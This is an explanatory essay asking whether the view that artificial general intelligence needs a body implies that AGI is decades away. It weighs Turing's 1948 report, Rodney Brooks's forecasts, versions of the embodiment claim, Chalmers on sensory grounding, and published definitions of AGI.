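# Does the claim that AGI needs a body imply that AGI is far off?

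## The argument that AGI is far off because it needs a body

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Some researchers hold that a machine can become generally intelligent only if it has a body, or only if it learns from acting in the physical world. Some of them conclude that AGI is decades away, because robots still handle ordinary objects badly and learn slowly.

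In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the mathematician Alan Turing (1948) considered building a thinking machine by replacing each part of a man with machinery. It would have television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and mechanisms for handling things, and a very large digital computer would control it from a distance. To find things out for itself, the machine would have to roam the countryside, which would seriously endanger ordinary citizens, and it would still have no experience of food, sex or sport. Turing called this "probably the 'sure' way of producing a thinking machine" but rejected it as too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to see what a brain more or less without a body could do in five fields: games, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

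The passage is famous in large part because of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and a founder of the robot maker iRobot, who discusses it in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*. Brooks ranks the 1948 report above Turing's better-known 1950 paper, which introduced the Turing test. On his reading, Turing praised the embodied approach as more likely to succeed and gave it up only because the technology of the day was too limited.

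Turing's own words bear this out, with some qualifications. He put "sure" in inverted commas and "probably" in front of it, and he applied the phrase to the whole project of replacing a man with machinery. The roaming enters as a condition of that project and a hazard of it. More important for what follows, a sure way is a way that would work. Turing did not write that it was the only way, and he went straight on to recommend trying another. The report therefore supports the view that a body would be enough, given everything else in the copied man, and gives little support to the view that AGI cannot do without one. (The date of publication is also less certain than it looks. Brooks gives 1970, while an online library that hosts Turing's report lists a first printing in 1968 and a second in 1969.)

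Turing's practical objection, that the equipment was out of reach, weakened with time. When Brooks wrote his essay in 2011, dozens of laboratories had robots that matched Turing's 1948 description fairly closely, with their computing done on nearby machines or in the cloud. These robots had not led to a thinking machine.

### The bare argument

In its shortest form the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

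1. General intelligence needs a body.
2. Robots learn slowly.
3. So AGI is decades away.

The argument's conclusion is about a timeline, which in this literature means a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Careful forecasters spread probability over many years instead of naming a single date, and often summarise the spread by its median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to exist. Someone with a median of 2045 might still put a 15 per cent chance on AGI arriving by 2030 and a 20 per cent chance on it arriving after 2080. A group's median forecast is the middle answer when its members' answers are sorted by date. "Decades away" is most naturally a statement about the median, and an argument for it has to give a reason to move probability from earlier years to later ones.

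The premise that general intelligence needs a body does not by itself imply that AGI is far off. A requirement delays AGI only if it is still unmet when everything else is ready. AGI also needs electricity, but that is no reason to think it is decades away. The need for a body could already be mostly met, if robots had gathered most of the experience that a general system requires. It could also be cheap to meet if a simulated body worked as well as a physical one, because a laboratory could rent the computing power to run the simulation.

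Some requirements in machine learning have caused no delay because the technology to meet them already existed. Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that speech-to-text systems depended on cutting up and filtering the sound signal before any learning began. The method was already available because telephone engineers had worked out during the twentieth century which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Brooks says engineers working on robot hands have no comparable technology for recording touch. He may well be right, but that is a separate claim about the state of engineering, and it does not follow from touch being necessary.

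Suppose everything else AGI needs would be ready in year A, and engineers would meet the bodily requirement in year B. If both lines of work go on side by side, AGI arrives in the later of the two years, max(A, B), and the body adds max(0, B − A) years. If A is 2040 and B is 2035, it adds nothing. If A is 2030 and B is 2050, it adds twenty years. The claim that AGI needs a body makes B relevant to a forecast but doesn't establish its value. The claim matters most to people who expect the rest of AGI soon. Someone who puts A at 2060 for other reasons can accept that a body is necessary and hardly change their forecast. The body would add more time than this only if the two lines of work cannot overlap, for example if robots must first gather experience from which the other abilities then develop, because the durations would then add up.

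The claim that robots learn slowly helps estimate B because it describes a rate. Estimating a date also requires knowing how much physical experience is needed, how fast the supply will grow, and how well simulation and human video can substitute for it, along with a view on whether something remains to be invented.

### How Brooks gets to decades

Brooks is the most useful case because he gives timelines. In his dexterity essay, he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to believe that humanoid robots will do manual jobs as well as people and more cheaply "any time within decades". He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Both predictions are about manual labour, so they apply to AGI only if one counts manual skill as part of AGI or thinks the other abilities depend on it.

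Brooks made his wider forecasts on 1 January 2018, most of them in the form "no earlier than" a given date. He reviewed them in July 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and left the original dates unchanged.

| Milestone | Date given by Brooks |
|---|---|
| AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | no earlier than 2030 |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | no earlier than 2030; by 2040, he hopes |
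| Affordable robot that can get around almost any US home | no earlier than 2035 |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | no earlier than 2048 |
| Robot that understands the existence of humans as a six-year-old does | not before 2050 |

Dexterous hands, the item most relevant to the argument from bodies, come well before the dog in the table. If hands were the only thing missing, these dates would imply a wait of roughly four to fourteen years from 2026. The waits of decades are for the dog and the six-year-old, which require attention, loyalty and some idea of other minds, and better hands would supply none of those. Citing Brooks for the view that the body makes AGI late therefore relies on his other doubts too. The dates are also lower bounds. "No earlier than 2048" is not a median estimate, and the median must be later, perhaps much later.

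His record gives some reason to take his "no earlier than" dates for home robots seriously. In 2018 he wrote that a robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would not reach the market before 2028. By July 2026 he had seen no reliable demonstration of even one of those tasks, and he now thinks he was too optimistic. However, he grades his own predictions, and a forecast that something won't happen before a certain date is easy to get right if the date is early enough.

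Brooks bases his dates on a general view of how technology develops. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an August 2026 essay, he estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. His main example is neural networks. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943, but networks overtook older methods of labelling images only in 2012. He adds that wide deployment takes further decades, and longer for hardware than for software. He heard a talk about a car driving itself near Munich in 1987, yet in 2026 driverless taxis from Waymo, the leading American operator, were still a small share of the cars in San Francisco.

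The ten to twenty years apply in full if general intelligence requires an idea that nobody has had yet, but they add little if that idea is already well developed. The decades of deployment matter less, because most questions about AGI are about when the first such system will exist. They would matter if robots had to be working in large numbers before they could gather enough experience. When a reader suggested that generative AI might be shortening the whole cycle, Brooks answered that people had made the same mistake about every earlier technology on his list. His cases support a slow base rate, but they can't establish whether a technology that helps with research will speed that research up, and much of the dispute about timelines depends on this.

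### Embodiment, grounding and the training of robots

A system is embodied if it has a physical or simulated body through which it senses its surroundings and acts on them. A robot vacuum cleaner is embodied, as is a figure that learns to walk in a physics simulator, but a chatbot that only answers typed questions is not. Brooks has spent much of his career on the idea, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarizes it, that true intelligence emerges from interaction with the physical world.

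Grounding is a link between a system's internal symbols and the things they represent. A child who has touched a stove connects the word "hot" with a sensation and with pulling the hand away, while a program that has processed the word only in text connects it with other words. A body could provide grounding, and cameras or measuring instruments might too.

Many researchers long expected that machines could not master language without grounding. Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, became fluent anyway by learning from enormous quantities of text. Brooks concedes that they worked far better than anything before them, despite having none of the grounding that everyone had thought they would need. This is a setback for the argument that AGI needs a body, because people had insisted most strongly that language required grounding. It does not refute the claim for other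 abilities. Fluent language is only part of general intelligence, and text already contains much that people with bodies have learned and written down.

Newer evidence for a missing link comes from perception. In a study that UCLA Health describes, researchers showed leading AI models a few dots arranged to suggest a moving human figure. Several models did not see a person, and one took the dots for a constellation of stars. When the researchers rotated the image by 20 degrees, even the best models failed. They explain that a lifetime of moving and acting anchors human perception, and that the models lack this experience. The failure is revealing, but the explanation has a weakness. According to the same account, even newborns, who have had no lifetime of acting in the world, recognise such displays as human. Evolution may have supplied the ability, and if so, some other kind of training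 might supply it to a machine.

Most attempts to teach robots manual skill start from recordings of people. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot remotely while a computer records its camera images and motor commands. According to the engineer Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, the operator usually moves a second copy of the robot, or uses a virtual-reality headset and controllers, and repeats a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. A neural network then learns to imitate the examples. Egocentric video instead records people doing tasks themselves, from a first-person view. Tesla has had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold a T-shirt or pick something up, and Figure, another maker of humanoids, announced in 2025 that it would train its robots on such video. This footage is easier to collect but doesn't include motor commands or touch. Developers can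 pool recordings from many tasks to train a robot foundation model, a single large network that they then adapt to particular robots and jobs.

### Who holds what

Brooks gives the need for a body as one of his reasons for thinking AGI is far off. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Jennifer Rodger argue along similar lines without naming a year. They describe human intelligence as social, embodied and collective, and they think this undercuts the claim that AI is about to surpass it. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets*, from a robotics group at Brown University, also maintains that language models still lack something profound despite their fluency.

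Others accept that AGI needs a body but don't claim that this makes it far off. Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that AGI requires embodiment and that embodiment is also the key to showing convincingly that a system has AGI. They reason that, because no objective test is widely accepted, people must judge subjectively whether a system has AGI, and a system that knew only language or could not succeed in the real world would not convince them. But a machine might have general intelligence for some time before it convinced anyone, so the need for a convincing demonstration could delay the announcement of AGI without delaying AGI itself. Neither claim is a forecast, so a person can accept both and still expect AGI within a few years.

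A third group denies that AGI needs a body. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that current LLMs are already AGI by reasonable standards. If they are right, the lack of a body cannot be delaying AGI. Their main example, as Erika Johnson reports for the University of California, is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They add that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio.

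Philosophers objected to the comment. In a reply to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Will Conner wrote that defenders of embodiment, as he understands them, require a system to receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it, and don't think there is anything magical about flesh. He also pointed out that Hawking was an embodied human being throughout his life. Hawking grew up with ordinary use of his limbs, so his case shows that general intelligence can survive the loss of movement. It offers no evidence on whether general intelligence could have developed in someone who had never moved or touched anything.

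## Strong and weak versions of the claim that AGI needs a body

Defenders and critics of embodiment often talk past each other, as they did over Hawking, because "AGI needs a body" can mean several things. Some people mean that a system must have a body for as long as it is generally intelligent. Others mean only that it must have learned from bodily experience, and they disagree about whether a simulated body would be enough and whether the experience has to be the system's own.

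Three versions cover most of what researchers defend. The strong necessity claim is that a physical body is part of what general intelligence is, so no system without one can have it. The physical-experience claim is that a system must learn from large amounts of physical action by machines, though it need not keep a body afterwards. The weak necessity claim is that a system must learn from acting or from records of action, which a simulated world or video of people may supply. (Someone can also hold that AGI needs a body because the term includes physical work, but that is a claim about the term.)

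"Action" here means the movement of a human, robotic or simulated body among objects. A record of action is a recording of this movement, such as a film or a log of a robot's motor commands. Written descriptions don't count. Every LLM has already been trained on an enormous number of them, so requiring them wouldn't explain what LLMs lack.

| | Must the body be physical? | When does the system need it? | Whose experience will do? |
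|---|---|---|---|
| Strong necessity claim | Yes | In use, for as long as it is to count as generally intelligent | Its own |
| Physical-experience claim | Yes | In training | That of any machines, pooled if need be |
| Weak necessity claim | No, a simulated one will do | In training | Its own, another machine's or a person's |

The physical-experience claim implies the weak one, since learning from the physical action of machines is one way of learning from action. The strong claim implies neither of the others, because it requires an intelligent system to have a body but doesn't specify how much the system must learn through it. A machine built with arms and all its knowledge already in place would satisfy the strong claim, so that claim might require the fewest hours of robot work even though its wording is the boldest.

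### What counts as a body

Part of the disagreement is about the word "embodiment". *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) defines it as spatial presence in the physical world and concludes that intelligence doesn't require it. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, hypothesises that general intelligence does require embodiment. But its definition includes simulated systems that sense and act on their surroundings, have a body subject to physical constraints and keep an identity over time. An agent that developed inside a good physics simulator would be embodied by this definition but not by Ma and Narayanan's, so if it became generally intelligent, that would be consistent with both papers' claims.

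Fellous and colleagues' position doesn't match any row of the table. They accept a simulated body, but they want the agent to explore for itself and keep adapting to feedback, so it needs the body during use as well as during training.

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in a position paper calling for research on embodied AI, use the word "embodied" much more broadly. They regard embodied AI as the necessary next step towards AGI, but they count as embodied anything that perceives and interacts with its environment and adapts by learning from it. Their example is an intelligent router that learns from the traffic in a telecommunications network. They also consider social-media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than LLMs, because these systems learn almost entirely from users' reactions. On this definition, a program could be as embodied as AGI requires without having limbs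 or a camera, and the clumsiness of today's robots would be no reason to think AGI is far off.

*Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) treats embodiment as "embodied sentience", the ability to feel sensations and have subjective experiences, and lists it among four things that LLMs need for human-level general intelligence. Building a robot might not meet that requirement, since nobody knows whether a robot with cameras and motors would feel anything.

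### The argument from existing intelligent animals

Fellous and colleagues give the following reason for their hypothesis:

1. The only examples of intelligent agents that everyone accepts, humans and other animals, have bodies.
2. Evolution connects the advanced behaviour of humans with the complex bodily behaviour of animals such as octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees.
3. So embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though it may not be sufficient.

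Bing Brunton, a biologist who took part in the workshop, adds a reason to think the connection is no accident. Brains evolved together with the bodies they control. A brain receives information about the world only through its body, and it can change the world only through muscles and similar organs.

The facts in both premises are hard to dispute, but they don't establish the conclusion. An intelligent animal proves that a thing with a body can be intelligent. To show that a body is necessary, one also needs a reason to think that having a body matters for intelligence, because the accepted examples share many other features. They all consist of living cells, eat, and descend from earlier animals. Fellous and colleagues don't infer that AGI must eat, and they accept simulated bodies, which none of the accepted examples has. They are therefore already judging which shared features matter,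 and the examples can't justify that judgement. Comparing intelligent animals with less intelligent ones doesn't justify it either, because both have bodies.

Ma and Narayanan make a similar objection. In their view, survival is just a difficult, long-running goal in a changing environment, and it required intelligence because it was difficult. A sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could then lead to intelligence too. This is also a conjecture, since nobody has produced general intelligence this way. But it offers a rival explanation of why the intelligent things we know of have bodies, and those examples fit both explanations equally well.

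*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) describes the difficulty as a sample of one. Humans are the only general intelligence we can study, so for each human feature, researchers have to ask whether any general intelligence would need it or whether humans just happen to have it.

Fellous and colleagues rest their case on agreed examples of intelligent agents, but Chen and colleagues have argued in *Nature* that today's LLMs already qualify as AGI. If Chen and colleagues are right, an intelligent agent without a body exists, and it is missing from the list only because other people dispute its status, some of them because LLMs have no bodies. Fellous and colleagues allow that LLMs may already be showing "simulated" general intelligence, which embodiment might turn into actual general intelligence. If the two kinds behaved identically, no test of what a system can do would tell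 them apart.

Paolo and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein in which one kitten controlled the movement of a carousel while another rode passively and saw the same things. Only the kitten in control developed normal vision. Both kittens had bodies, so the experiment, unlike the list of animals, separates the effect of acting from the effect of watching. It gives a reason to doubt that machines can learn all they need from video. But it is doubtful how far the result applies to machines, because image-recognition networks learn to label photographs without ever moving, which the experiment would not have led anyone to expect.

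Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the same workshop, thinks human-like AI requires continual learning and some form of embodiment for grounding. He nevertheless predicts that the first genuine human-like systems will appear by the mid-2030s, and that they won't be LLMs.

### What language leaves out

Tan and Jaiswal think that only a system acting in the real world would convince people that it was AGI, and they also argue that AGI itself needs embodiment. They grant that many individual abilities don't need it, but argue that a general system has to reason correctly about the physical world, and language supplies only a compressed interpretation of that world. The caption "a room with toys on the floor" suggests a mess, which is an opinion. "Pork belly can be eaten" assumes that it has been cooked and that the eater has no allergy or religious objection. Even abstract planning depends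 on physical facts, since a route is unusable if the ceiling is too low or the floor too weak.

Tan and Jaiswal are largely right about language, but to conclude that AGI needs a body, they must also assume that only embodied experience can supply what words leave out. Some of their examples count against this assumption. People don't sense how much weight a floor can bear; they look it up or ask an engineer. Tan and Jaiswal also observe that any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat comes down to other people having eaten bananas of a similar shade without harm. That knowledge does come from experience, but it is other people's experience, passed on.

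Their definition of embodiment covers virtual environments as well as physical ones, which puts their claim about achieving AGI closer to the weak version than to the strong one. The demonstration they want is far more demanding, because an AI system would have to control a robot in live, uncontrolled situations in the real world for an extended period. The system would need a physical body for this test, but it could in principle pass after learning everything in simulation. They also point out that the LLMs of 2023 made up facts and did badly at common sense. Those failings could have had many causes, so they don't show that the LLMs needed a body.

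Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, presents a related case in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025). His target is the plan to reach AGI by joining models of text, images and action into one large system. He includes tasks such as repairing a car or untying a knot in what AGI must be able to do, so some of his argument depends on that definition. The rest is about understanding, and goes roughly like this:

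1. Many problems in the physical world can't be fully represented in symbols.
2. LLMs are good at predicting symbols, and they probably do it with a large stock of rules of thumb instead of a model of the world.
3. So fluent language is poor evidence that a system understands the world, and a general system needs something like a physical world model.

Much of the dispute over Spiegel's second premise concerns the board game Othello. Researchers trained a network on sequences of legal moves and found that they could read the board position from its internal states. Some people took this as a sign that a system trained only to predict the next symbol forms a model of what the symbols describe. Spiegel answers that Othello is already symbolic. He argues that the moves completely determine the board, and that people can play a whole game with pen and paper but can't sweep a floor that way. He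 adds that the network had learned rules that don't hold in every game, for example that B4 is empty if it wasn't played before A4.

He makes the same point about language with the sentence "The fridge is in the apple". A person rejects it because they know the sizes of fridges and apples. With enough text, a program could learn a special grammatical rule that blocks this combination of words, and it would correctly reject the sentence without knowing anything about size.

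Spiegel identifies a real risk in judging a system by its fluency, but he traces it to the training method. He argues that a network trained only to predict the next symbol will learn whatever is easiest, which is seldom a world model. Robot data alone wouldn't fix this, because a network trained to predict a robot's next motor command could also learn shortcuts. Spiegel wants systems to learn by interacting with an environment, with one perception system for images, text and video and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving about. A simulated environment might be enough for much of that learning.

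The floor-sweeping example also conflates knowing how to sweep with having the arms to do it, and a system might have only the knowledge.

He also claims that repeating the success of LLMs with embodied systems would take forms of data that "we simply don't have". His expectation that the multimodal approach will fail in the near term relies heavily on this claim, which is about the supply of data and is separate from his arguments about symbols.

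### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan agree with the critics of LLMs that intelligence requires grounding, but deny that grounding requires a body. They take five established definitions of intelligence and find a set of properties that would satisfy all of them: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They then check whether each property requires a body.

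In their view, prediction doesn't need grounding, because LLMs predict language extremely well from statistical patterns. Motivation does need it, because an agent must rank some states of its environment as better than others, and symbols alone contain no such ranking. People can supply one, as they do when they rate a chatbot's answers and developers train it on the ratings. To understand causes, an agent must act and see what changes. Its environment must have consistent rules but could be digital. Learning from experience requires a ranking of states and a method of improvement, and programs that taught themselves chess and Go by trial and error already had both.

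As an example of such an intelligence, they imagine a language model that works on the internet, keeps files as its memory and writes its own tools. Its task is to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It might sell code fixes, data processing or small programs, compare the returns and do more of whatever pays best. A cooperative person transfers money for it, completes identity checks and gets it past websites that block bots.

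The weakest part of the argument is its list of properties. Ma and Narayanan admit that other definitions could lead to other conclusions, and anyone who thinks the human range includes handling objects will say the list is incomplete. They also specify that the helper in the example only follows instructions, so all the ideas are the agent's. This protects the claim that the agent is intelligent, but the agent still relies on the helper's body.

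Ma and Narayanan accept that AI will probably arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent simulated environment is hard to create. They also allow that physical experience may be the only practical way to acquire intuitions about physics, though they don't think intelligence requires those intuitions. Their argument shows at most that a route without a body is possible, but a timeline depends on which route developers complete first. If the route without a body took a thousand times as much computing power, it would make no difference to the date. Someone could therefore accept everything Ma and Narayanan argue and still expect AGI to depend on robots. They don't estimate how many more resources the route without a body would take, so their view that embodiment will probably come first isn't based on a measurement.

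### Whether thinking itself could require a body

The strong claim needs a different kind of reply, because its defenders hold that intelligence without a body is impossible, not just expensive. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) examines a closely related argument, that LLMs can't think because they have no senses and genuine thought requires senses. He focuses on the second premise, which he states as the thesis that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. He counts awareness of one's own body as a sense, and says his arguments work just as well if the thesis is about sensing and moving together.

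Chalmers's test case is a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, a man created fully formed and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who would still be certain that he existed. Avicenna's man has senses that he isn't using, so Chalmers instead imagines an AI system that has no senses and does arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system is easy to conceive of, and Chalmers holds that what we can conceive of is possible unless something defeats the inference, such as a discovery that thinking has a hidden nature that involves the senses.

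He considers several candidates for such a discovery, including the theories that all concepts are partly made of sensory experience and that all thinking partly consists of processes in the body. In each case he finds it plausible that some thinking depends on the senses or the body, but he finds the claim that all thinking does poorly supported. Even if we reserved the word "thinking" for creatures with bodies, a machine could meet every other condition for thinking. Chalmers calls this "schminking" and says that a machine that did it would be on a par with humans who think. Similarly, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities would matter just as much if philosophers called its intelligence by another name.

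Chalmers describes his arguments as "far from conclusive", and a reader who doubts that conceivability is a good guide to possibility will give them less weight. The arguments also allow that a pure thinker would have limitations. It couldn't fully grasp "red" or "loud", or concepts of bodily action such as walking and dancing, and it wouldn't know how to ride a bicycle. Language would help a good deal, because a being that reads about Barack Obama or water can think about them much as people think about things they know only from newspapers. Such a being would still have gaps in its bodily know-how.

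Chalmers doesn't discuss how anyone would produce a pure thinker. He thinks a human born with no working senses would very likely never develop the ability to think. This is consistent with his thesis, because the thesis covers all possible thinkers and the remark is about human biology. So his argument can weaken the strong claim but barely affects the physical-experience claim, whose defenders can agree that pure thinkers are possible and add that nobody will manage to train one.

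Bakshi, who writes from a law firm, reaches a similar conclusion about the strong claim in a preprint. The paper lists 23 constraints on general intelligence and examines embodiment through AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Bakshi finds good support for the view that human concepts grow out of bodily experience, but says the claim that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence "goes beyond the available evidence". Bakshi defends the moderate position that embodied grounding provides cognitive structures that training on language alone can't.

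This is weaker than it may sound. It is compatible with getting the structures from video or a simulator, and it doesn't show that AGI needs those structures. The paper is also somewhat inconsistent, because Bakshi's rule is to include only constraints that any general intelligence would require, and embodiment is on the list.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an agent is trained entirely in a physics simulator, where it walks, stacks blocks and breaks things, and it matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. The weak claim allows for this agent, but the other two rule it out, so its existence would refute them. Defenders of the strong claim might say that the agent has a physical body, the computer it runs on. Ma and Narayanan answer that a computation gives the same result on any suitable machine, so the hardware contributes nothing to the agent's behaviour. If a computer did count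 as a body, every chatbot would have one and the strong claim would exclude nothing.

A better objection is that the agent has learned about a world that differs from the real one. Bakshi points to research in which robots trained in varied simulations still lost some of their skill in the real world, since no finite set of simulations captures all of real physics. How much this matters depends on what the agent is for. Tan and Jaiswal assume that AGI means competence in the human world under ordinary physical laws, and by that standard a simulator must closely match reality in the respects that affect the agent's tasks.

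The weak claim allows for a model trained only on video of people, because the video records action, but the physical-experience claim excludes it, because no machine did the acting. Conditions set by both sides of the wider debate also exclude it. Fellous and colleagues require an embodied system to get feedback from its surroundings, and this one only watches. Ma and Narayanan think no body is needed, but they still say that an agent has to interact with its environment to understand causes, so they would find the model lacking until it could try things out. They do cite work in which systems learned physical concepts such as gravity from images alone. Video also shows the effects of people's actions. A viewer who sees someone push a glass and sees it fall can learn what pushing does, even without having chosen the push. The weak claim assumes that such second-hand experience is good enough,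 which makes it more permissive here than the views of many self-described advocates of embodiment.

In the reverse arrangement, a model trained only on text writes the control code for a robot, so it gets access to a body only after training. If being connected to a body were enough, this system would meet the strong claim's requirement, and any LLM could easily do the same. To avoid this, defenders of the strong claim have to say that the body must shape the system's thinking, and explain how much shaping is enough. Bakshi objects on these grounds even to systems that learn from real robot recordings, because they start from a model pretrained on internet text and pictures. A child builds concepts through movement and then puts words to them, whereas these systems acquire the words first, which Bakshi calls a developmental inversion.

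The order in which a machine learns language and bodily action may not matter much. Chalmers reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt the internal representations of text-only models for bodily action with brief extra training. On one interpretation, text already supplies much of the background that acting requires. If a text-trained model with a robot attached were generally intelligent, the physical-experience claim would be false. The weak claim would also be false unless the model had learned from what the robot did.

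The last case is a model that learned from years of robot work and now runs on a server with no robot. The physical-experience claim is meant to allow such a model to be generally intelligent. Under the strong claim, the model would lose its general intelligence when an engineer unplugged the robot and regain it when the engineer plugged the robot back in, although nothing inside the model had changed. Chalmers distinguishes theses that require a present capacity to sense from theses that require only a past one. A defender of the strong claim could retreat to the second kind and say that the system must once have had a body of its own.

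The claim that a system must have had a body at some point is hard to defend, because models can be copied. If engineers copy a model trained with a body to a second server, the copy has never had a body, yet it is internally identical to the original. Chalmers mentions a similar thought experiment that Peter Unger devised in 1966, about a being that comes into existence exactly like someone who has lost their senses, without ever having had any. For people this is a fantasy, but developers copy models all the time. Either the copy is as intelligent as the original, in which case a system needn't have had a body itself, or two identical files differ in intelligence because of their histories. Chalmers notes that some philosophers would accept something like the second answer for thought, since they believe that what a thought is about depends on the thinker's connections with the world. But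 that would be an odd basis for a forecast, because the original and the copy would do everything equally well.

Under the physical-experience claim, one group of robots could gather the experience for all later copies of a model, so developers would have to meet the requirement only once for each line of models.

### What developers would have to build

The versions differ sharply as construction projects. The last row gives the alternative for people who think AGI needs grounding and no body.

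| Position | What developers must build | What they can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Strong necessity claim | A physical body with sensors and moving parts that works as part of the system's thinking whenever the system is in use | Any fixed quantity of robot recordings |
| Physical-experience claim | Robots that act in the physical world in large numbers or for a long time, equipment to record what they sense and do, and a model that learns from the results | A body for the finished system or its copies |
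| Weak necessity claim | A simulator realistic enough to learn from, or a large collection of human video, and a training method that turns either into general ability | Physical robots |
| Grounding without a body, as Ma and Narayanan propose | A digital environment with consistent rules, an agent that can act in it, and outside feedback on which results are better | A body of any kind, physical or simulated |

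## Whether the definition of AGI includes physical work

The definitional claim is that AGI needs a body because the term should be reserved for a machine that can do everything people do, including physical work. Someone can hold this view while believing that no mental ability depends on a body. Its best-known illustration is the coffee test, proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a kitchen it has never seen and work out how to make coffee. A machine that can't hold a cup will fail, however intelligent it is. But if AGI means an AI that could replace any employee who works from home, a program on a server could qualify.

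The definitional claim is about the use of a word, so no experiment can settle it, but it can change the forecast date for AGI considerably. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to match remote workers in 2032 and to match people at physical work as well in 2045. They can give either year as their date for AGI, depending on whether their definition includes physical work, but they still expect AI that can do remote work in 2032. The physical-experience claim is different because, if it is true, even AI that can do remote work can't be developed until the necessary robots exist.

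The definitional claim also does not require the machine to learn in any particular way. A language model trained only on text would pass the coffee test if someone connected it to a robot and it made the coffee.

### What published definitions require

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 article on military technology to describe systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. This includes work in factories and on battlefields, though he may have meant only the thinking involved. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term among computer scientists from 2001, using it more narrowly for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do.

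In *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues (2023) stay close to the narrower meaning. They rank systems by how well they perform and by the range of non-physical tasks they cover, including learning new skills. They consider physical ability something that makes a system more general, but not a condition for AGI. They also accept that a system may need a body to build up the knowledge of the world that some cognitive tasks require.

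Of the nine definitions and related concepts that Morris and colleagues review, one plainly requires a robot. The psychologist Gary Marcus set five tasks for AGI: understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols, and working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. OpenAI's charter, which refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is harder to classify. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robotics, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. The word "most" also leaves it unclear whether an AI that could do all office work but no manual work would qualify, since that depends on how one adds up the value of work.

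*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that Morris and colleagues exclude embodied tasks without explaining why, although physical tasks look no harder to turn into tests than mental ones. It treats the exclusion as a value judgement that ranks the mental above the physical. The complaint about the missing explanation is mostly fair. Morris and colleagues remark that AI's physical abilities seem to lag behind its other abilities, but that is a reason to expect physical abilities later, not to leave them out of the definition. There is also an obvious economic reason to include them. An AI that worked only through a screen might write all the software and many of the research papers, but people would still have to grow the food and build the houses.

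In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its actuators or sensors. They score systems on ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10 per cent. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent in 2025.

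The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten with a fuller version of the theory that has sixteen broad abilities, including smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement, movement speed and movement control. So psychologists who study human intelligence count bodily skills as abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues chose to drop them. If they had kept those five and weighted all fifteen equally, and GPT-5 had scored zero on each of the five, its total would have been 38 per cent.

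In their results, GPT-5 also falls short of AGI for reasons unrelated to its lack of limbs. It scored zero out of ten on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience and retain what it learns. Under this definition, physical dexterity would not have brought it any closer to AGI.

A later Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), partly includes the body. It proposes ten faculties, and one of these, generation, includes "the ability to control a body or robotic actuators" alongside writing, speaking and operating a computer. It doesn't cover touch, smell and the sense of temperature in detail, because their importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear. It proposes comparing an AI system with a sample of adults on each faculty, but leaves open how to combine the tests within a faculty. If evaluators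 averaged the results, a system could make up for being unable to control a body by writing well. If they required a system to match people on each ability, a chatbot would fail.

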